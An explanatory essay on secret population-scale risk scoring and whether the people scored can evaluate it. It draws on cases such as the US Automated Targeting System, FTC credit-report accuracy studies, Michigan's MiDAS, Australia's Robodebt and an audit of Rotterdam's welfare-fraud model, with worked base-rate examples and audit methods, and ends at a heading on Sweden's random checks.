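# Whether secret population-scale risk scoring can be evaluated by the people it scores

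## What is secret population-scale risk scoring, and what would evaluating it involve?

Population-scale risk scoring means giving everyone in a large population a risk score, a number or rank that estimates how likely a person is to do or suffer something, and using it to decide whom to check, refuse or watch. Governments score travellers and benefit claimants this way, and companies score borrowers, tenants and job applicants. Some of these scores are widely known, such as credit scores in the United States, but others are used for years before the people scored learn of them. For example, US border officials began rating travellers with the Automated Targeting System (ATS) in the late 1990s, but the public learned of it on 2 November 2006, when the government described it in the Federal Register, its daily publication of agency rules and notices.

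Few people read the Federal Register, but four weeks later the Associated Press (AP) explained to a general readership, in *Homeland Security assigns terror scores to travelers* (2006), that computers were rating virtually everyone who entered or left the country. The ratings drew on how people paid for their tickets, where they liked to sit and what meal they ordered. A senior customs official told the AP that airlines and cruise lines had at first supplied the data voluntarily, and that a law passed after the attacks of September 2001 required them to from 2002. The few civil liberties lawyers who had heard of ATS thought it screened only cargo, and so did some law enforcement officers.

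According to the Department of Homeland Security's notice, *Privacy Act of 1974; System of Records* (2006), the department planned to keep travellers' risk assessments for up to 40 years, including those of people it considered low risk, in case their profile changed. Travellers could not use the Privacy Act, the US law on government files about individuals, to find out whether the Automated Targeting System (ATS) held a record on them, to inspect it or to contest it.

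Officials have given conflicting accounts of whether travellers received a score at all. The Department of Homeland Security's *Privacy Impact Assessment for the Automated Targeting System* (2006), dated three weeks after the notice, refers to "any individual's risk assessment score". The following August, U.S. Customs and Border Protection (2007), the agency that runs ATS, issued a revised notice. According to the revision, only cargo received scores, and the system compared travellers with scenarios, which were patterns of suspicious activity that analysts had drawn from past cases. The agency may have been correcting a loose phrase or choosing a softer one, and no outsider could inspect the system to find out. I doubt the difference matters much, because a traveller who matches a scenario joins the group that officers examine more closely, and that amounts to a ranking with at least two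 levels.

### How data become an action

The passenger part of ATS took in flight manifests, airline reservations, visa files, watchlists and records of earlier border crossings and seizures. It collected nothing directly from travellers. A model then turned the data into an assessment. In ATS the model was a set of rules, some national and some that local users wrote for their own operations. In other systems it is a statistical formula fitted to past cases.

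The department did not disclose its rules, but the AP found a harmless example in a government document on data mining, a rule that anyone sponsoring more than one fiancée for immigration at the same time is probably committing fraud. Commercial rules can be odder. *The Scored Society* (Citron and Pasquale, 2014) cites a federal complaint against a credit card company that treated card payments for marriage counselling, therapy or tyre repairs as signs of credit risk.

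The operator flags a person for action when the model's score exceeds a threshold, and someone then acts on the flag. Under ATS, an officer had to review the information before taking any adverse step, usually "secondary inspection", meaning further questions or a search. The department argued that this could do a traveller no more harm than a random inspection, which everyone at the border risks. That seems right for a single trip, but it is wrong over many trips, because a rule keeps picking the same person for as long as the data behind it stay the same, while random inspections are spread across travellers. The department partly conceded this by telling officers to correct mistaken records promptly so that they would not cause further checks on later trips.

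The following example uses invented numbers to show how often such a system might be right, because there are no published error rates to work from here and government officials could not tell the AP whether ATS had caught any terrorists. In this example, an authority scores 10,000,000 people, and the suspicion is true of 0.1% of them (the base rate), or 10,000 people. The threshold correctly flags 80% of those 10,000 and wrongly flags 1% of everybody else.

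| | Suspicion true | Suspicion false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8,000 | 99,900 | 107,900 |
| Not flagged | 2,000 | 9,890,100 | 9,892,100 |
| Total | 10,000 | 9,990,000 | 10,000,000 |

About 7.4% of the flags are correct (8,000 of 107,900). The other 99,900 are false positives, people wrongly flagged, and there are more than twelve of them for every true case the system finds. This can happen even when the model works properly, because the 1% error rate applies to a group 999 times as large as the group of true cases. With a base rate of 0.01%, only about 0.8% of the same system's flags would be correct.

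The authority could reasonably reply that the score is some 74 times better than random searches, because it finds one true case in every thirteen or fourteen people flagged, rather than one in every thousand searched. That improvement may justify delaying an innocent traveller for five minutes, but probably not depriving an innocent claimant of a year of benefit payments. The answer also depends on whether the same sort of people are repeatedly among the 99,900 wrongly flagged, which the table doesn't show.

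The system classifies 99.0% of people correctly. An operator might well quote that figure, but it would be misleading, because a system that flagged nobody would classify 99.9% correctly. A real authority could not fill in the second row of the table, because it learns the truth only about the people it checks and would not know about the 2,000 it missed.

### What can stay hidden

A scored person here means anyone the system scores, whether or not the score leads to action. The operator can withhold four separate things from that person: the existence of the system, its rule (the data, the model and the threshold), the person's own score, and any action that followed from the score.

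Systems differ in which parts they keep secret. American borrowers know that credit scores exist and can see their own, which on the common FICO scale runs from 300 to 850, but Citron and Pasquale describe the method behind it as a closely guarded trade secret. US immigration enforcement had a tool called the Hurricane Score, which from February 2019 rated noncitizens from one to five on how likely they were to abscond. According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), the Department of Homeland Security's public list of its AI systems showed the tool as retired in July 2026. Anyone can now learn from that list that the score existed, but not what rating they received. Such lists can also disclose tools late. The same update revealed that a translation tool for immigration interviews had been in use for a year.

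The action is the easiest of the four to overlook. In 2006 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital civil liberties group, objected that the ATS notice left out what might happen to a person as a result of a risk assessment. An agency can hide this even from someone its officers have stopped. An AP investigation, carried in PBS's *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with 'suspicious' travel patterns* (2025), found that the Border Patrol records the number plates of millions of drivers and that an algorithm flags cars whose routes look suspicious. According to a letter of protest from Senator Markey's office to the border agency, officers then stop the flagged car on a pretext, so the driver knows about the stop but not the real reason for it.

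A person's chances of doing anything about a secret depend heavily on whether she suspects it exists. In 1988 the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele distinguished shallow secrets, which people know exist although the content stays hidden, from deep secrets, whose existence the affected people do not suspect. *Deep Secrecy* (2010), by the legal scholar David Pozen, extended the distinction to governments. In Pozen's example, a boss holds a closed meeting about an employee's performance. If the employee knows the meeting took place, she can ask about it, guess what was said, or start looking for another job. If she doesn't, nothing prompts her to look into it. Freedom-of-information law has the same weakness, since it is hard to request records one does not know exist, as Unredacted's blog post *What is Deep Secrecy* (2010) points out.

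Pozen treats secrecy as a matter of degree. A secret's depth depends on how many people know that something is being kept from them, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and how early they know it. It also depends on how the secret is described, a difficulty Pozen calls the problem of specification. For example, ATS was never a secret if it is described as border officers assessing travellers. But until November 2006 it was a deep secret to nearly everybody that a computer rated every passenger partly on seat and meal choices, and that the government meant to keep the rating for 40 years.

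Almost nobody had heard of the Automated Targeting System (ATS), though it had left some public trace. It was a module of a larger customs database, and the Department of Homeland Security had treated the published notice for that database as covering ATS too. A few lawyers knew the name but thought the system was for freight. I suspect such partial knowledge protects a secret better than silence does, because people who already have an explanation for something have little reason to ask about it.

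### Judging, contesting and consenting

"Evaluate" can cover three activities that need different information. Judging a system as a whole means asking whether it finds what it is meant to find, whom it burdens, and whether it is lawful and worthwhile. Contesting means showing that one's own score, or an official's action based on it, is wrong. Consenting means agreeing to be scored, with a real option to refuse.

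Evaluating one person's score is different from evaluating the whole system. One of the 99,900 innocent people in the example could win her appeal without changing the system for the other 99,899. A system could also be well worth having overall and still be wrong about her. Citron and Pasquale address the two separately, proposing that regulators be able to test scoring systems for fairness and accuracy, and that individuals get a meaningful chance to challenge decisions based on a mistaken score.

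| If this is hidden | Judging the system | Contesting one's score | Consenting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Rule | Partly blocked: error rates can still come out, reasons cannot | Partly blocked: the person cannot tell which facts counted | Mostly blocked: the terms are unknown |
| Own score | Hardly affected | Blocked, unless the action gives the score away | Hardly affected: consent comes before the score |
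| Action that followed | Partly blocked: nobody outside can add up the harm | Mostly blocked: nothing prompts a challenge | Mostly blocked: the stakes are unknown |

People need to see the rule listed in the table to judge whether a meal order should count at all. Anyone with the list of flagged people and the results of the checks can calculate the 7.4% without seeing the model.

A hidden rule makes a score hard to contest, even when people can correct their data. After the public comments on ATS, the agency agreed to let travellers see their own airline reservation data and ask for corrections. It had no procedure for correcting the risk assessment itself, reasoning that the assessment would change once the data did. That helps a traveller with a wrong birth date on file, but not one whose data are accurate and whom the rule misjudges. In the worked example, all of the 99,900 could have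 files without errors. The department also said that a traveller pulled aside because of ATS might not know the reason, and should not, since knowing could reveal its methods.

Consent also fails for a reason that disclosure does not fix. The department itself said in 2006 that there was effectively no way to withhold consent except by not travelling or not shipping goods. Even a traveller who had read every page about ATS had only that choice, so knowledge, though necessary for consent, was far from sufficient.

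### What is left of the question

A person who is wholly unaware of a scoring system cannot evaluate it, because evaluating something means forming a judgement about it. A passenger who doesn't know that ATS rates passengers has no judgement, good or bad, about the practice, and better evaluation methods could not change that.

Two kinds of judgement come close to evaluating a secret scoring system but don't quite count. A woman who writes an angry letter after officers search her on six trips in a row has supplied useful evidence about the system, but she thinks she is complaining about the officers. A man may believe that governments should never secretly rate their citizens, and his belief covers ATS whether or not he has heard of it. Pozen gives this second kind of judgement real weight. Public rules about what officials may keep secret, and by what process, let citizens argue about a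 class of secrets without knowing what any of them contain. But someone with only a view about the class cannot tell whether a particular system is right in 7% of its flags or in 70%.

Evidence does bear on three looser versions of the question: whether people can evaluate a system later, in part, or through others.

ATS is an example of late disclosure. The 2006 notice drew 641 comments, and in response the agency cut the general retention period from 40 years to 15, opened reservation data to the people it concerned, and dropped two provisions for using ATS in background checks. It kept rating travellers, and the Department of Homeland Security's *Privacy Impact Assessment Update for the Automated Targeting System* (2017) describes a system still in use ten years on. Pozen argues that disclosure matters most while officials are still deciding, but by the agency's own dating the passenger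 module had been running since 1999. The comments therefore came about seven years after the decision to use it, and they changed the terms of that decision. This is a single case, known mainly from the operator's own documents, and commenters in 2006 had no error rates to comment on.

Borrowers are in the "in part" position because they know their score but not the formula. "Through others" usually means through lawyers, journalists, regulators or campaigners. A Dutch court struck down the welfare-fraud system SyRI after civil society groups sued, and reporters obtained and tested the model that Rotterdam used to pick benefit claimants for investigation. Finding the systems can be most of the work. *Screening & Scoring*, an overview by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US campaign group, describes an investigation of more than 14 months that found 29 automated decision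 systems in 20 agencies of the Washington, D.C., government. Few residents could have done this themselves, and they would first have needed a reason to investigate.

All three versions depend on somebody finding out. People found out about ATS because the department, while updating its paperwork, decided that a module it had long left under another system's notice should have its own.

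## What can only the scored person tell an evaluator?

An authority can learn a good deal about its own risk score without speaking to anyone it scores. It knows whom it flagged and what its investigators decided, which is enough to calculate the 7.4% in the worked example. But that calculation assumes accurate files and correct decisions by investigators, and often only the person scored knows that one of these assumptions is false. She may also know an innocent reason for a pattern that looks suspicious, and she knows how the flag harmed her.

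Most of the evidence comes from credit files and benefit-fraud systems, where people knew or eventually found out that someone had judged them. Travellers whom the Automated Targeting System (ATS) rated before 2006 presumably knew the same kinds of things about their own files, but they had no occasion to report them.

### Errors in the file

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) measured the first kind of error by asking people to check their own credit reports. Maneesha Mithal, an FTC official, described the 2012 study to a Senate subcommittee. Researchers invited consumers at random, and 1,001 took part. With a trained helper, each participant checked their reports from the three national credit bureaus for mistakes that might affect their credit. They checked 2,968 reports in all. The helper encouraged anyone who found a mistake to dispute it with the bureau, as the Fair Credit Reporting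 Act allows. The researchers then drew the reports again and counted an error as confirmed if the bureau had changed the entry. They had the company behind the FICO score calculate a new score from the corrected report.

| Result | People | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed a potentially important error | 262 | 26% |
| Got at least one report changed | 206 | 21% |
| Saw their score change | 129 | 13% |
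| Moved to a better risk tier | about 50 | 5% |

Lenders charge more in the worse tiers, so an error had probably made credit more expensive for about one participant in 20. The main errors were in credit accounts, such as wrongly recorded balances or late payments, and in debts sent to collection agencies. A bureau has little to check a lender's reported balance against, but the borrower can check it against her own statements.

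Serious errors in credit reports look more common when one counts people rather than reports. Turner, Varghese and colleagues (2013), in *Comparing FTC and PERC Studies on Measuring the Accuracy*, argue that errors with a large effect on scores are rare. By their count, corrections raised the score by 25 points or more in 2% of the FTC's reports and in just under 1% of the reports in their own 2011 study. According to the FTC, about 5% of the people in its study saw a change of more than 25 points. Both the 2% and the 5% can be right, because each person had about three reports. The lower figure is roughly the risk a lender runs by pulling a single report, and the higher one is the share of people with a serious error in at least one report.

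### Investigators who confirm the wrong person

Wrong balances are the easier errors to deal with. An operator usually judges its score by how many flags its investigators confirm, so a wrongly confirmed flag counts as a success. If investigators in the worked example confirmed all 8,000 true cases and also wrongly confirmed 5% of the 99,900 innocent people flagged, the operator would count 12,995 successes, of which 4,995 would be mistakes.

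| | Suspicion true | Suspicion false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8,000 | 99,900 | 107,900 |
| Confirmed | 8,000 | 4,995 | 12,995 |
| Cleared | 0 | 94,905 | 94,905 |

The authority would now calculate that 12.0% of its flags were correct (12,995 of 107,900), although the real figure is still 7.4%. Of the people it had confirmed as wrongdoers, 38% would be innocent. If it refitted its formula to the confirmed cases, the new version would flag people partly for resembling the innocent ones.

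The distortion grows as the offence gets rarer. With a base rate of 0.01%, about 0.8% of flags would be correct, but the authority would calculate 5.8%. If it picked the same number of people by lottery, it would calculate 5.0%, nearly all of it from innocent people. So nobody could easily use these figures to distinguish a score that is 79 times better than chance from a lottery.

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment insurance agency used a program called MiDAS to identify fraud and set penalties. Gilman (2026), in *Code and Consequences*, reports that MiDAS accused over 40,000 people with no human involvement, and that an audit later found 93% of the accusations wrong.

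The 93% comes from an early and partial review. According to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017), the system had flagged 53,633 cases. The state re-examined 22,427 of them and found no fraud in 20,965. The computer alone had decided the re-examined cases, according to Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Staff had played some part in deciding the rest.

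The final figures are lower and more informative. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) covers 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. The unemployment agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 that the computer made alone and 44% of the 22,589 that it passed to an investigator.

The 44% should worry an evaluator more than the 93%, because human review is the usual answer to complaints about false positives. The 44% is also not far from the 38% in the worked example, so the assumption that investigators wrongly confirm 5% of innocent people doesn't look extreme.

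Michigan complicates the idea that only the accused can expose a wrongful confirmation. After a congressman and others pressed it, the agency found these errors by reviewing cases in which the accused had not appealed. Many of the accusations must have been weak enough for a second look to overturn them. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes records, obtained by the Detroit Free Press, which suggest that a data-import fault often led MiDAS to accuse people without all the information it needed.

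A reviewer who rereads a file can find only the accusations that the file doesn't support. If the file looks convincing but is wrong, somebody has to bring in a fact from outside it. The Michigan agency said that appeal hearings often brought out facts it had not had.

### Reasons that the data do not contain

In most of the cases Michigan reversed, the claimant had received too much money but had not meant to cheat. Fraud depends on intent, which the payment data don't record. If two claimants report the same wrong wage for the same week, their data are identical, even if one lied and the other misread the form.

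In other Michigan cases, the agency relied on an employer's quarterly wage figure and later discovered that the person had not earned the money in the weeks she claimed benefits. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began with pilots in 2015, applied the same kind of reasoning to hundreds of thousands of people. Robodebt matched data and did not produce a risk score, but it similarly used records to flag people for action.

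A Royal Commission later set out how the scheme worked, in an overview that the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces. The welfare department compared the income that a person's employer had reported to the tax office with what she had declared while on benefit, and told her to explain any difference online. If she didn't reply, or agreed with the employer's figure, the department spread the income evenly over the fortnights of the period. It then charged her a debt for every fortnight in which the average was more than she could earn on full benefit. By law, however, her entitlement depended on what she actually earned in each fortnight.

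In an invented case, a woman earns $1,600 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and lives on benefit for the other 13 with no earnings. Her employer correctly reports $20,800 for the year. Averaging spreads this evenly, at $800 a fortnight, so she seems to have hidden $10,400 while claiming. Nothing in her file is false, so she needs to show when the money arrived, using her old payslips or bank statements.

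### What the flag cost

Operators know what they spend on an investigation, but they have no reason to record the harm it does to the person under investigation. Gilman reports that MiDAS issued repayment demands with penalties of 400%, that more than a thousand of the people it accused declared bankruptcy, that marriages broke up, and that people lost houses and jobs because of damaged credit scores. In its own account of the reversals, the state mentions refunds of more than $20.8 million, which are easy for an agency to count but don't measure the other harms.

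These costs can determine whether a score is worth using. The worked example has about 12.5 false positives for each true case. If a false flag costs an innocent person $50 in lost time, the system does about $620 of harm for every true case it finds. If it costs $5,000, the harm is about $62,000. The $50 and $5,000 figures are invented, but an authority that has never asked the people it wrongly flagged cannot say which is closer to the real cost.

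*Accountability and justice*, the report of an Australian Senate inquiry, estimates that under Robodebt the government raised $1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people and pursued about 381,000 of them for almost $752 million.

### Complaints as evaluation data

People usually think of a right to contest as protecting the person who uses it. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) analysed 65 submissions to an Australian consultation on AI ethics and found that, although they disagreed about much, they shared the view that contestability is about protecting individuals. Most of the submissions came from academics and companies, so they show what institutions think a right to contest is for, not necessarily what scored people think.

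*Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024), a report that followed a workshop of officials, technologists and lawyers, argues that challenges have a second purpose because they can also reveal systemic errors. A person who contests a decision has a strong motive to check it and often has information that the agency lacks, so each challenge also tests the system. If an agency sorts its challenges by rule, office or data source, clusters will show it where to look for errors. Landau and colleagues therefore want agencies to monitor the number and nature of challenges, and to treat a high rate as a possible sign that the system needs redesign or withdrawal.

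A good example comes from Idaho, which in 2011 began using an automated tool to set budgets for disabled people's home care under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme. The state's legal aid office soon received many calls from people whose budgets had fallen sharply and who didn't know why. A single call could have been bad luck, but the number of them led lawyers to sue in 2012. The lawyers had to fight first to establish that an automated system was involved, and then to get its formula, which the state called a trade secret. The system took account of factors it should have ignored, and this came to light only after recipients became involved.

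What challenges reveal also depends on what the people deciding them are willing to hear. Landau and colleagues describe hearings about care in which the legal test is medical necessity, but the judge asks only whether the assessor entered the right answers into the algorithm. Only 60 of the assessment's 286 questions count. If a claimant explains that she needs two hours to get out of bed, the judge may rule this irrelevant, even though it is highly relevant to whether the algorithm works.

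Robodebt shows how an agency can collect such evidence and fail to use it. According to the Australian website YourLifeChoices, 450 people took their debts to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which can remake government decisions, from July 2016 to March 2018. The tribunal decided 416 of the cases, leaving 265 debts unchanged, varying 10 and setting aside 141, or 34%. The reasons for its decisions were far more damaging than these totals, which alone might have led an official to conclude that the scheme was mostly sound. In *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Shorten, speaking as the responsible minister, told parliament that from 2016 the tribunal had made a series of decisions questioning the legal basis for averaging.

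The department rejected the tribunal's reasoning and carried on averaging. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports the Royal Commission's finding that the department's failure to appeal also kept the decisions out of public view, because only the tribunal's second tier would have made them public. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) quotes the Commission's finding that neither department involved had a system for reviewing tribunal decisions or bringing important ones to senior officers. The appellants supplied a steady run of real cases in which the method failed. The government did not need them to discover the legal problem, because its own lawyers had raised doubts about averaging in 2014.

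### Why so few people contest

Most wrong decisions go uncontested. In Michigan, appeals resolved just under 5,000 of about 67,700 fraud findings, or 7%. The agency later reversed about 70% of the findings that nobody appealed, so a claimant's failure to appeal was almost no evidence that the accusation was correct.

Some people never properly learn of the accusation. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports the state auditor's finding that in 2014 the agency did not properly notify people whom MiDAS accused, so they could not appeal in time. In the Robodebt pilots, only about 40% of people contacted the department. Many of the debts were years old, and the department wrote to whatever address it had on file.

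Some scored people know about the accusation but cannot answer it. The Australian department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months, but its letters asked about earnings up to five years back. Some employers had closed. Some people didn't want to approach a former employer because they had parted badly or were embarrassed to reveal that they had been on benefit. The department had also deliberately left its compliance team's phone number off the letters to push people online. Lyons and colleagues list cost, time and ignorance of legal rights as general barriers. Legal help is also scarce. Landau and colleagues report that Arkansas has one legal aid lawyer for every 18,000 people poor enough to qualify.

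People also give up on disputes. In 2015 the FTC followed up with 121 participants in its credit study who had an unresolved dispute. Of the 84 who still believed their report was wrong, 42 planned to drop the matter. These people had already had a helper, knew the procedure and had filed a dispute once.

Help seems to make a large difference to whether people check their credit reports for errors. Turner and colleagues cite a 1992 study for the credit bureaus' trade association in which only 8% of people refused credit asked to see their report. In the FTC's study, where a helper sat down with every participant, 26% found something to dispute. The groups differ in other ways, but the gap is large enough to suggest that most people with an error never look for it.

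### Misreporting and unfair samples

Scored people have an interest in the answer, so someone who did cheat may also say that the flag was wrong. Honest people also misremember, as the FTC's follow-up shows, where 37 of the 121 people (31%) now accepted the information they had once disputed. The bureaus had agreed to some change for 79% of the original disputants, but this doesn't fully confirm that those people were right, because a bureau may sometimes find it easier to alter an entry than to defend it. An evaluator should therefore check what a person says, which is usually possible for a balance or a pay date but much harder for intent.

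People also misreport against their own interest. Some Robodebt recipients logged on and confirmed their employer's annual figure, which was correct, without any warning that the department would average it and bill them. Gilman reports that MiDAS's notices led people to admit fraud inadvertently. An agency that counts such answers as confessions collects bad data from honest people, and it would get better data by telling them why it is asking.

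The other objection is that people who complain are not a representative sample of those with grounds to complain. Michigan allows a rough test. Open Minds reports that only 8% of appealed fraud findings were upheld, which implies a 92% error rate, while the later review of findings that nobody appealed reversed 70%. The two sets of cases don't match exactly, but the appeals evidently overstated an error rate that was still very high. Landau and colleagues report that fewer than 5% of appeals succeed in the kind of benefit hearing they describe, so the success rate depends heavily on how the hearings work. That makes it a poor estimate of how often a system errs, though a sudden rise is still worth investigating.

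To estimate an error rate, an evaluator has to choose a sample of people instead of relying on those who come forward, and few of the people chosen may take part. In the pilot for the FTC study, 3% of the people invited took part, with rates of 5.3% among those with scores of 800 or more and 0.8% among those with scores between 600 and 649. The low participation among people with low scores would have hidden errors where they were most common, because the pilot suggested that 21% of people with scores below 700 had a confirmed error that mattered, compared with about 10% of everyone.

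The FTC responded by planning to send more invitations to people with low scores and to pay them more ($75 versus $25). It also arranged to compare participants with anonymised credit reports of people who had not replied. It hoped payment would raise the response rate to 25%, but Turner and colleagues put the actual rate at 3.9%. The final sample matched the public on credit scores, but it could still differ in ways that don't appear in credit reports. The FTC worried that people who had been through bankruptcy might be too embarrassed to take part, and bankruptcy records are a known source of errors.

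The same design would work for a secret score. The authority in the worked example could pick 1,000 of its 12,995 confirmed cases at random and give each person a helper, a fee and a look at the file. If 38% could show they were innocent, the margin of error would be about three percentage points, small enough to establish that the score's real precision was near 7% and not 12%. But the authority would have to show 1,000 people the file, and they would have good reason to talk about it.

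## How much can an audit find without the people scored?

An authority that wants to keep its scoring secret can't show 1,000 scored people their files, so it needs a way to check the score without them. It can commission an audit, a structured test of a system against a stated standard by someone other than the people who run it day to day. Most audits of risk scores don't involve the people scored. An auditor with the model and the records can work out which facts raise a score and which groups the model flags most often, which no scored person could do alone. It is much harder for an auditor to find the cases the system missed.

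### Code, records and invented users

Auditors rarely read source code; Bekavac and Mayer (2026) cite a review of 176 algorithm audits in which only one had done so. They examined the code of the system that picks posts for users of the social network X, which has published about 615,000 lines of it. Starting from the timeline a user sees, they traced each decision back to whatever produced it, ignoring old code that the live system no longer calls. At 13 points they could go no further because X had not released the model, service, list or setting involved. The parts that filter and rank posts were the hardest to inspect. For example, the code marks down posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by a default factor of 0.75, but the live system may use a different number.

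The code of a risk score could be just as incomplete. For example, the rules that local users wrote for the Automated Targeting System (ATS) would probably not appear in the program. An outsider also cannot confirm that the published code is the code that runs.

An auditor who has the working model can skip the code, feed in real or synthetic records (ones a program generates to resemble real ones) and look at the scores. An auditor without the model can sometimes rebuild it. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) describes how the French campaign group La Quadrature du Net rebuilt the family benefits agency's fraud model in 2023. The group had only the formula that the model was built to optimise, and it tested its replica on invented profiles.

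Auditors often test websites by creating fake accounts and watching how the system treats them, a method called a sock-puppet audit. This would rarely work for a secret score. An invented traveller would need a passport, inventing a benefit claimant would be fraud, and the auditor would not see the score in either case.

Comparing outcomes across groups takes much less access, because it requires only counts. In 2021 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights examined the tax administration's fraud algorithm for childcare benefits using only tables of its past decisions and their results, split by group. According to Zaccour and colleagues, the comparison later served in legal proceedings as evidence of indirect discrimination.

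Regulators can demand any of this material, at least in principle. Zaccour and colleagues note that data protection authorities may have the power to audit algorithms but often lack the resources, and usually investigate in other ways.

### Internal review

The people with the best access to a secret system work for the organisation that runs it. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) sets out a procedure for internal audits, called SMACTR after its stages.

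| Stage | What the auditors do | Main documents |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Settle what the system is for and which principles it should meet | Ethical review, social impact assessment |
| Mapping | Find out who built what, interview them, and start a list of possible failures | Map of the people involved, interview findings |
| Artifact collection | Gather the developers' records, or have the missing ones written | Checklist, descriptions of the data and the model |
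| Testing | Try to make the system fail | Test results, chart of risks by likelihood and severity |
| Reflection | Compare the results with the principles and decide what to change | Plan for fixes, design history, summary report |

Internal auditors can stop a system before it scores anyone, whereas outside auditors usually begin after the harm has started. Raji and colleagues try an internal audit procedure on two invented projects. One is a tool for detecting child abuse, where a false positive could separate a family and a missed case could leave a child to be hurt. They think the audit might well end in the tool's cancellation, but they give a full worked example only for the other project, a photo booth that detects smiles. Because both projects are invented, the paper doesn't show what happens when auditors ask a real agency to give up a tool it wants.

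Raji and colleagues admit that internal auditors share their employer's interests and that an audit can become a way to manage the employer's reputation. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, add that outsiders do not find such audits credible, partly because organisations rarely share the results. In February 2024 the UK's Department for Work and Pensions assessed its own model for choosing which Universal Credit claims to check for fraud. The department found statistically significant disparities for every protected characteristic it analysed, including age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*. The public learned of this because the Public Law Project, a campaign group, obtained the assessment under freedom-of-information rules.

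If a system is a deep secret, internal review may be the only audit it gets, because no outsider knows to ask for another.

### Rotterdam's model, from the inside

One of the fullest outside audits of a government risk score examined the welfare-fraud model of Rotterdam, a city with about 30,000 people on benefits. From 2017 to 2021, the city used a model it had built with the consultancy Accenture to give each of them a score between 0 and 1, and referred the top tenth for investigation. It investigated 1,000 to 1,500 people in a typical year, so people in the top tenth were likely but not certain to be checked. Some investigators asked for bank statements, and others visited homes, where they reportedly counted toothbrushes. According to Lighthouse Reports, the investigative newsroom behind the audit, few of the people investigated realised that a machine had scored them.

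The newsroom sent freedom-of-information requests to governments across Europe and spent nearly two years getting what it needed. Rotterdam first released the code it had used to train the model, a list of the inputs with their relative importance, its own performance evaluations and a handbook for its data scientists. In autumn 2022 it agreed to hand over the trained model. The training code alone would not have been enough because it does not contain the finished scoring rule.

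Rotterdam refused to release the training data, citing privacy, and instead sent a web page of charts showing how each input was distributed. The reporters found the individual records behind the charts in the page's source, without names, phone numbers or postcodes. The city said this should not have happened and asked the newsroom to delete the data. After consulting lawyers and privacy experts, the newsroom decided to keep the records for the analysis and delete them after publication. Without the accident, the reporters would have had a working model but no real records to run through it, because charts of one input at a time don't show which characteristics go together.

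The model takes 315 inputs, including age, gender, neighbourhood, language skills and caseworkers' comments on a person's appearance. It consists of 500 decision trees. Each tree applies up to nine tests to a person, such as whether she is a woman, and produces a number. The city's software built the trees in sequence, each to correct the errors of the ones before. The model adds up the 500 numbers and scales the total to a score. The city trained it on people it had already investigated, labelled "fraud" or "no fraud", but the "fraud" label also covered unintentional breaches of the rules.

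The reporters tested two standards of fairness. Statistical parity requires that two groups have the same chance of a flag:

P(d = 1 | G = 1) = P(d = 1 | G = 0)

Here d = 1 means that the model flags the person, and G is the group, for example women (1) and men (0). Controlled statistical parity requires the same for people who are alike in their other characteristics, C:

P(d = 1 | G = 1, C = c) = P(d = 1 | G = 0, C = c)

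To test statistical parity, the reporters scored the real records and compared the groups. To test the controlled version, they made two copies of the records, set everyone's gender to male in one copy and female in the other, and scored both. Each person then had two scores that differed only because of gender. They did this for all 315 inputs, making more copies where an input had more than two values.

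| Characteristic | Real records | Altered copies |
|---|---|---|
| Being a woman | Average score 0.01 higher than men's | Almost 0.02 higher; 1.25 times as likely to be flagged |
| Being a parent | Over-represented among the flagged by a factor of almost 1.7 | With one child, over-represented by a factor of 1.09 |
| Not having passed the Dutch language requirement | Almost twice as likely to be flagged | More than 1.5 times as likely as someone who passed 720 days ago |

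The two columns measure different things. Parents were much more likely to be under suspicion, but mostly because of characteristics that go with parenthood, such as having been in a relationship, rather than parenthood itself. By contrast, an audit that reported only the raw averages would have understated how heavily the model penalised being a woman, because other characteristics partly offset the penalty.

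About 20 inputs measure some aspect of language. When the reporters changed all the Dutch proficiency inputs together, people with poor Dutch were about 2.2 times as likely to be flagged as people with good Dutch. Age mattered most, and changing it alone could move the average score from 0.45 to 0.559, with younger people scoring higher. Yet only 52 of the roughly 12,700 training records were for people under 27, while a representative sample would have had about 880. An auditor could discover this shortage without interviewing any young claimants.

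Scored people did contribute to one part of the audit, the choice of profiles to test. The reporters could run any profile through the model, but 315 inputs have too many combinations to test them all, so they drew on more than a dozen interviews with people who had been through fraud investigations to choose profiles. One of these profiles, a migrant mother, was more than five times as likely to be flagged as a single Dutch man.

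In its own evaluation, Rotterdam found the model 50% better than picking people at random. In the city's random checks, about 21% of claimants had broken some rule, so if that improvement held for ordinary claimants, about 31% of flags would be right. This result is not comparable with the worked example, in which the score was 74 times better than chance, because with a base rate of 21% even a perfect score would be less than five times better.

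The reporters could not test whether the model was wrong more often about some groups than others, because the city withheld the fraud labels. The figures above would look the same if people with poor Dutch did break the rules more often, perhaps because they misread the forms. The code included a script for testing whether the model over-selected particular groups, but the city confirmed that nobody had used it. The city said it had suspended the model because other internal assessments had found bias it could not remove.

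### Sweden's random checks

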